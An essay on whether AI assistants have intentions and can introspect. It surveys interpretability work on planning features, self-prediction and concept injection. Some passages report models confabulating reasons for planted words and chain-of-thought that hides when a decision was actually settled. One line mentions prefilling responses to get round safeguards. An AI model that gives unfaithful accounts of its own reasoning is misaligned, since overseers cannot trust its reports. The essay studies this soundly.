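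Keshet and his opponents may also be talking partly about different things. People don't usually blame a dog for digging up a flower bed, even if it intended to get its bone. A language model could similarly have simple intentions without being responsible for anything. Cappelen and Dever go further and claim that ChatGPT makes plans and acts on them much as people do.

### When the likeness fails

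Suppose the woman stops arguing from the assistant's likeness to her. It has no brain and no ancestors, its words are almost worthless as evidence, and she can't tell whether anything in it functions as an intention. It doesn't follow that the assistant has no intentions. If she knows that she has an intention, she knows that a creature with a human brain, body, ancestry and upbringing can have one, but she can't learn from that one case which of these an intention requires. Similarly, a cook who has made bread only once, with flour, water, yeast, salt and a wood fire, knows that these together make bread, but not whether bread needs salt or a wood fire.

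To show that the assistant has no intentions, someone has to name a condition that every intention requires and show that the assistant doesn't meet it. Searle, Baker and Keshet each try to do this, and their arguments don't rest on likeness. Without such a condition, discovering that the assistant is unlike her doesn't change the woman's probability that it has intentions. She started at 10%, but a follower of Searle might have started near zero and a follower of Dennett much higher, and she can't tell which of them is right from what she knows about her own intentions.

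## Evidence from language models: internal plans and self-reports

Researchers can change the state behind a language model's words and see whether the words change too, which nobody can do with the woman's colleague when he says that he intends to go for a run. As the model reads or writes, it turns each word into a long list of numbers and recalculates the list in each of many layers. These numbers are its *activations*, and anyone with full access to the model can record them or alter them in the middle of a sentence. A model trained on human writing would produce "I'll send it at six" with or without an intention, but researchers can use its activations to look for evidence that the sentence alone can't provide.

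### Representing the world and acting in it

In *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, Goldstein and Levinstein (2026) test whether language models have internal states that represent the world and whether the models have robust dispositions to act. They say that nearly every theory of belief and desire requires some combination of the two.

Their main example of representation comes from the board game Othello. Li and colleagues trained a language model on lists of moves without describing the rules or the board. It learned to make mostly legal moves, although there are far too many possible positions to memorise. The researchers then trained a separate program, a *probe*, to guess from the model's activations alone whether each of the 64 squares was black, white or empty. The probe was wrong only 1.7% of the time.

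A successful probe shows that a model's activations contain some information, but not that the model uses it. Millière and Buckner (2026), in *The Philosophy of Language Models*, describe a stronger test, which involves choosing between singular and plural verbs. For example, "The keys to the cabinet" needs the verb "are", although the nearest noun, "cabinet", is singular. When researchers erased the information about singular and plural from a model's activations, the model got worse at choosing the verb, so it must have been relying on that information.

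Goldstein and Levinstein argue that language models satisfy the main conditions philosophers have proposed for representation. They say the models' states carry information, affect behaviour, figure in sensible reasoning, mirror the structure of what they represent, and come from a selective process rather like evolution. The last condition matters for accounts like Dretske's, on which a state gets its content from its history. They mostly leave aside theories that treat content as basic or tie it to conscious experience, so readers who hold such theories have less reason to be persuaded.

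Even if they are right, this establishes only intentionality, because a state that tracks which squares are black is more like a belief than an intention. A test for intentions would ask whether a model's outputs are stable enough that pursuing a goal best explains them. Goldstein and Levinstein think that the behaviour of models in games suggests complex plans, but they call the evidence inconclusive.

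They add that questions about action mainly concern the chatbot, not the language model inside it. *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) describes a system like the woman's assistant as a model plus a "harness", ordinary code that writes prompts for the model, calls tools such as email and keeps track of the task. After the reply "I'll send it at six", the harness might put the job on a list and call the model again at six. In between, the model might do nothing for her. That gap doesn't rule out an intention, since the woman still intended to post her letter while she was thinking only about an invoice. But what lasts until six would then be a line of text, which is more like a note in her diary than like the state that led her to write the note.

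### Choosing a rhyme before writing the line

Iwan Williams, a philosopher at the University of Copenhagen, has looked specifically for intentions in language models, as he explains in an interview, AITEC Philosophy Podcast's *Iwan Williams*. He looks for states that direct what a model does, as the list in Anscombe's example directs the shopper. He also asks whether these states can concern the distant future, leave details open, commit the model to one course of action and shape its further planning. He takes the last two requirements largely from Bratman.

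One candidate is what Eric Todd and colleagues call a function vector. Given the pairs "rich, poor" and "young, old" and then the word "up", a model will answer "down". Todd's team found a pattern of activation that plays a large part in producing such answers. When they inserted the pattern while the model was reading the word "common" with no examples, the model produced "rare". The pattern seems to represent the task of finding opposites, and it causes the model to perform that task.

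The other candidate comes from research that Anthropic published in 2025. Its researchers gave Claude the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", and Claude continued with "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". Claude might have improvised word by word and looked for a rhyme only at the end, or it might have chosen the rhyme first and written towards it. To find out, the researchers built a simplified copy of the model whose parts are easier to interpret. They found that a feature associated with "rabbit" was active at the end of the first line, before Claude had begun writing the second.

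They then changed the feature to see whether it affected the line. When they suppressed "rabbit", Claude ended the line with "habit" instead. When they put in "green", Claude ended the line with "green", which didn't rhyme. The earlier words changed too, so that the line led up to its new ending.

This is better evidence of a plan than any sentence beginning "I intend", because it doesn't depend on what Claude said about itself. Claude no doubt learned from human poems to prepare its rhymes, but that only explains how it acquired the state. Rosenberg could still say that the feature isn't about rabbits, but both sides of that dispute could accept that the intervention shows what the feature does.

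It is harder to tell whether the feature directs the line or only predicts it. A regular commuter can predict every word of a station announcement without intending any of them. Because the program writes what the model predicts, a single state could be both a prediction that "rabbit" is coming and an instruction to write it. When Claude reads someone else's couplet, a similar state might help it guess the ending.

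Williams thinks the answer depends partly on what we mean by a function. If a state's function is just what it contributes to the system's behaviour, the "rabbit" feature has the function of directing the line. On a more demanding view, a state's function is what training selected it to do, much as evolution selected hearts for pumping blood. A model trained only to predict existing text writes nothing during training, so its states may have been selected for predicting, and their power to direct writing would be a side effect. There is a stronger case that a model also trained on its own replies has states whose function is to direct writing. Most chatbots have had such training, so on this view the woman's assistant is more likely to have such states than the raw model it began as.

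Williams finds less evidence of commitment. Once a model has settled on a rhyme, other possible rhymes still influence the words it writes. If the woman had settled on the postbox in the high street, we wouldn't expect her to keep drifting towards the one by the canal. Williams concludes in his abstract, listed on PhilPeople, that models have states that resemble intentions in many respects but differ from them in important ways. The models' planning also covers short distances. "Rabbit" came seven words after the end of the first line, whereas the woman's intention had to last forty minutes.

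Models that write out their reasoning before they act provide another kind of evidence about commitment. *The belief-action gap in language model agents* (2026) measures how likely an agent is to take its eventual action at different points in that reasoning. Before any reasoning, the agents gave that action an average probability of 34%, not far above the 25% that would reflect no preference among four actions. By the study's measure, the typical decision was settled 49% of the way through the reasoning. The probability of the eventual action typically rose above 80% and stayed there from 65% of the way through.

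The agents' choices tended to become settled, as Bratman says intentions do, but the agents kept reasoning long afterwards. In 37% of decisions, the choice was settled before the text first mentioned an action as a choice, so a reader who took that text for a record of the agent making up its mind would be misled. A high probability is also not enough for an intention, as the man with hay fever shows.

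### Whether behaviour has to come first

Researchers who look for mental states this way list the features of, say, an intention, find an internal state that has them, and conclude that the model intends something. In *Interpretability (Propositional and Mechanistic) Needs Behavior*, Friedman and Duede (2026) object that the same state may fit several descriptions, and that only a wide range of behaviour can show which of them is right.

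They give the example of believing something versus accepting it, which means acting as if it were true without necessarily believing it. The woman may plan her evening around the six o'clock collection even though she half suspects that the notice on the postbox is out of date. We could find out whether she believes the notice by raising the stakes. If the envelope held a job application due that night, she might go and check. A probe that finds a state linked to true sentences can't show whether the model believes those sentences or only accepts them.

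Friedman and Duede make a similar point about Williams's evidence on commitment. In their version of the rhyming example, a model heading for "hat" writes a line that would also suit "cat". Williams counts the influence of the unused rhyme against commitment. They reply that people often carry out a plan in a way that leaves them a Plan B. The woman might take the high street because it has a second postbox further along, and still intend to use the first.

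When Anthropic's researchers suppressed "rabbit", Claude ended the line with "habit" instead. This is what someone with a backup plan would do, but it doesn't show that Claude had one, because "habit" may simply have been the next most likely rhyme. To separate these explanations, researchers could compare how the model responds when something makes its first choice unsuitable and when something merely distracts it. A model committed to a plan should change the plan in the first case but keep it in the second.

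Friedman and Duede propose tests of roughly this kind, in which researchers vary a model's training and instructions, the prompts, the tools it can use and how much of the conversation it retains. To test the assistant, researchers might delay the sister's flight, disable the email tool, add an unrelated request such as a question about the weather, or make the conversation much longer. An assistant that intended to send the letter should find another way when email fails, and it should still remember the letter after the unrelated request.

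They take their argument for starting with behaviour from Krakauer and colleagues, who made the same complaint about neuroscience. Someone who had studied only an ostrich feather would be unlikely to work out that flight exists. It helps to know first that birds fly by flapping their wings, and then to ask what feathers contribute.

However, behaviour alone brings back the problem of imitation. Varied tests make imitation a less likely explanation, but examining a model's internals can rule out some explanations directly. Friedman and Duede accept that internal studies are worth doing and deny only that they matter most. In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) combine the two approaches. They have a model find its way across a grid to a goal, compare its moves with the best possible ones, and examine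 its internal representations. If a model changed its route sensibly when an obstacle appeared, and researchers found that a state representing the goal was guiding the change, the case for an intention would rest on both findings.

### Predicting oneself

The evidence so far concerns whether a machine could have an intention. For the argument to start from the machine's own case, the machine would also have to *know* that it has an intention. The assistant would need its own version of step 1, "I know that I intend to send this letter", and that claim would need a basis beyond the sentences it had learned from people.

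An early experiment tested whether models know things about themselves that others can't learn as easily. In 2024 Felix Binder and colleagues trained models, including versions of GPT-4, GPT-4o and Llama 3, to predict their own responses to imaginary prompts. For example, a model might predict whether its answer would favour a short-term or a long-term option. They also trained a different model on the first one's responses. The first model still predicted itself better, so it seemed to have information that its behaviour didn't provide. Morris and colleagues reasoned similarly about people when they compared choosers with observers who had seen the same choices.

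Siyuan Song and colleagues offered another explanation in 2025, which is that models are good at predicting any model that resembles them, and each model resembles itself most. Similarly, a woman's identical twin, with no access to her mind, may predict her behavior better than a stranger can, even if both have read her diary.

Song's team tested this by asking 21 openly available models about grammar and about which word is likely to come next. A model's knowledge of these things shows in the probabilities it gives to different sentences. If the model can also introspect, its answers to direct questions should match its own probabilities better than those of a nearly identical model. The team found no such advantage. This is a problem for Binder's conclusion, though a model might lack special access to its knowledge of grammar and still have some access to a plan it is carrying out.

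The word "introspection" covers different things here. Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, prefers to call what Binder's team studied self-modelling, because it concerns how a model *would* respond, not the state it is in. Similarly, the woman may know that she would be annoyed to find the postbox sealed without being annoyed now. Step 1, however, is about a state she is in at five o'clock.

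Lindsey describes another study that is closer to the human experiments on choice. Plunkett and colleagues trained GPT-4o and a smaller version of it to make decisions using randomly generated weights for the features of the options. The models could then report the weights fairly accurately without seeing their own choices. This resembles what Morris and colleagues found in people, but it concerns a lasting tendency rather than an intention to do a particular thing.

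Iulia Comsa and Murray Shanahan suggested in 2025 that a model's self-report is introspective if it accurately describes an internal state and that state helped to cause the report. In their example, a model might work out its "temperature", the setting that controls how random its word choices are, from how strange its writing has become.

Song's team objected that anyone else could notice the same thing by reading the text. They proposed that introspection must be more reliable than any method that takes as little computation and is available to an outsider with no special knowledge of the situation. Philosophers have disagreed about people in the same way. Comsa and Shanahan's definition would allow someone to introspect by interpreting her own behaviour, as Ryle thought people do, while Song's requires what Byrne called privileged access. Since step 1 claims only knowledge, meeting Comsa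 and Shanahan's condition might be enough for it. But if a machine learned of its intentions by reading its own words, its reports of them would give us no evidence beyond those words.

### Planting a concept

Lindsey, a researcher at Anthropic, tested whether a model's reports depend on its internal states by changing those states. In his method, *concept injection*, he records a model's activations when someone asks it to talk about, for example, bread, and subtracts its average activations for other words. The difference is a pattern that roughly represents bread. He then adds this pattern to the model's activations while it is doing something else.

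In one experiment, he told the model that researchers can inject thoughts into models and asked whether it noticed one. He used 50 concepts and counted a success only if the model said it noticed something before mentioning the concept, and then named the concept correctly. Claude Opus 4.1, the newest model he tested, succeeded about 20% of the time when he injected the concept at the most effective strength and in the most effective layer, about two-thirds of the way through the network. When he injected nothing, the ordinary released models never claimed to notice a thought in 100 trials.

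The order of events matters because a model might learn what is affecting it by reading its own answer. This sometimes happened. With the pattern for "amphitheaters", Opus 4.1 first denied noticing anything, then used the word "amphitheaters" for no apparent reason, and only then remarked that this was odd. Carruthers thinks people learn what they have decided in much the same way.

Lindsey also wanted to rule out reports that come straight from an impulse to say a particular word. Suppose someone stimulates a model so that it tends to say "love", then asks what it is thinking about. It may start with "I am thinking about", as such answers usually do, and then add "love" because it is being pushed to say that word. Its answer is true, but nothing in the model registered that it was thinking about love until it said so. Parent's error theory explains human self-reports in a similar way.

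However, a model has to do more than mention the concept to answer "yes, I notice an injected thought". Lindsey asked unrelated questions whose correct answer was no, and found that the injections didn't make the model more likely to say yes in general. He takes this as indirect evidence that the model registers something about its own state, but says he has not found the representation that does so. One simple possibility is a mechanism that detects activations that are unusual in the context, which could detect an anomaly without any general ability to access the model's internal states.

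A "yes" that names the injected concept is more reliable than a "no". Suppose researchers inject a concept in half the trials. Zero false alarms in 100 trials is compatible with a true rate of up to about 3%. Even at 3%, a "yes" that names a concept would be right about 0.20 / (0.20 + 0.03), or 87%, of the time. If we count every other answer on the injection trials as a "no", a "no" would be wrong 0.80 / (0.80 + 0.97), or 45%, of the time. These figures depend on how Lindsey asked. When he asked only whether the model was experiencing anything unusual, without explaining the experiment, it seemed to notice the concept in just 2 of 50 answers.

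### Asking whether a word was intended

Another of Lindsey's experiments is closer to the argument about intentions. He shows the model a sentence that has nothing to do with bread and asks it to say the first word that comes to mind. Instead of letting the model answer, he writes "bread" into the conversation as if the model had said it. Then he asks the model whether it meant to say that or whether it was an accident.

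Claude usually answers, correctly, that it was an accident. People with an anarchic hand disown its movements in much the same way. But the answer alone doesn't show that Claude consulted any earlier state. Claude could have reread the sentence, worked out what it would probably have said, and concluded that "bread" was unlikely, as a stranger reading the conversation could.

Lindsey therefore repeats the experiment with the same conversation, but injects the pattern for "bread" into the model's activations while it is reading the original sentence, before "bread" appears as its answer. Claude now often accepts the word as intended and makes up a reason why it came to mind. In one example, it started to explain what had made it think of bread, then found the explanation far-fetched and backed away from it.

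He ran this with 50 pairs of sentences and words, and added several controls:

- An unrelated concept did not have the same effect, so it wasn't enough to disturb the model in some way.
- Injecting "bread" after the planted answer, while the model was reading the question about it, didn't work either. The concept had to be there beforehand.
- He checked that the model could still copy out the original sentence while the concept was present, in case the injection had simply made it misread the text.

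Opus 4 and Opus 4.1 showed the largest effect, and several other Claude models showed a smaller one. The effect was strongest in a layer just past the middle of the network. Injections at that layer had not worked well in the earlier experiment, so detecting an injected thought and checking whether an output was intended may involve different mechanisms.

The controls make it hard to explain the answers by the text alone. The two versions of the conversation would look identical to a reader, but Claude answered them differently, so it must have used something left over from before "bread" appeared. Lindsey suggests that part of the network compares the word in the answer with a stored record of what the model was going to say. Such a check might be useful because people often write part of a model's response themselves to get round its safeguards.

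The evidence that Claude has access to an earlier state comes from inducing a false report, since Claude never produced the word "bread". Suppose someone could secretly swap a photograph in Johansson's experiment and also alter the participant's memory so that he remembered preferring the new face. If he accepted the photograph only when his memory had been changed, we would learn that he was consulting his memory. In the same way, Claude's mistake is evidence that it was consulting an earlier state.

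The state Claude consults may still not be an intention. Lindsey puts "intentions" in quotation marks and describes them as representations of the model's predicted output. The injected pattern comes from a model that is about to talk about bread, so it may include a readiness to say the word, or it may only bring bread to mind. A person can think of bread without intending to mention it, and asking "Did you mean to say that?" doesn't distinguish the two when the instruction was to say whatever came to mind.

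Wegner and Wheatley's cursor experiment raises the same problem, since there too the matching word had to come before the act. Claude may likewise be inferring from an earlier matching thought that it meant to say "bread". If so, its answer depends on an internal state, but that state is a thought of the right word at the right time rather than an intention to say it.

### What would separate a report from a way of talking

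The assistant might say "I'll send it at six" only because it has learned to talk that way, in which case the statement depends only on the conversation. If the statement reports an intention, it should also depend on the internal state that will lead the assistant to send the message. To distinguish these possibilities, researchers need to change that state, keep the conversation the same, and see whether the statement changes.

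Suppose researchers found a state in the assistant that determined when it would send the letter. They could change this state so that the letter went out at nine, although the conversation still indicated six, and then ask the assistant when it intended to send it. If it said six, it would be following the conversation, but if it said nine before writing anything that revealed the change, its answer would depend on the state that controlled its action. In Lindsey's experiment, the planted concept affected what Claude said about a word, but he didn't show that the same state was about to produce that word.

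Even the answer "at nine" would not settle Bernecker's question of which attitude the assistant was reporting. A state that represents sending the letter at nine could belong to a plan, a wish or a guess about what someone else will do. Researchers would have to plant each of these in turn and see whether the assistant said "I intend to" only for the plan. For future work, Lindsey raises the related questions of whether models can report more complex states, such as preferences or whole propositions, and whether they link a state to the assistant as distinct from the user. The last question is close to Baker's. An assistant that represented "someone will send the letter at nine" without marking that someone as itself would be like the woman who approves of the rota but has forgotten that desk 12 is hers.

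Passing all these tests would not refute an eliminativist. Lindsey's results show that a network can contain something broadly like the mechanism in Parent's error theory. An eliminativist can say that one pattern of numbers triggers another and that neither is about bread. But passing the tests would at least show that the assistant's "I intend" is connected to something that does what intentions do, which we can't learn from the sentence alone.

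Human confabulation shows why researchers have to test the connection case by case. Nisbett and Wilson's participants relied on shared ideas about why people choose things, and a language model has learned many such ideas. When Opus 4.1 noticed an injected concept, it often added that the thought felt intense or out of place. Lindsey could confirm that the model had noticed the concept and named it correctly, but not that anything in the model matched the added description. So a single answer may contain both an accurate report and an invented explanation, much as Joe knew that he had left the van but made up the wish for a Coke.

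However, psychologists mostly had to use swapped photographs, hidden influences or patients with divided brains to expose errors in people's self-reports, whereas Lindsey had to choose strengths and layers carefully to get Claude to succeed one time in five. He describes failure as the norm. He finished his experiments before Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 4.5, so his figures describe earlier models. The most capable models he tested did best, but the ranking of the others didn't closely follow their general ability. Training for conversation also mattered, since no model without it succeeded more often than it raised false alarms.

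Machines are easier to study than people in one respect. Desmurget couldn't tell whether the current had given his patients a real urge to move or only the feeling of one. Researchers who plant a plan in the assistant can then copy it, ask one copy what it intends, and let the other run until nine to see whether it sends the email.
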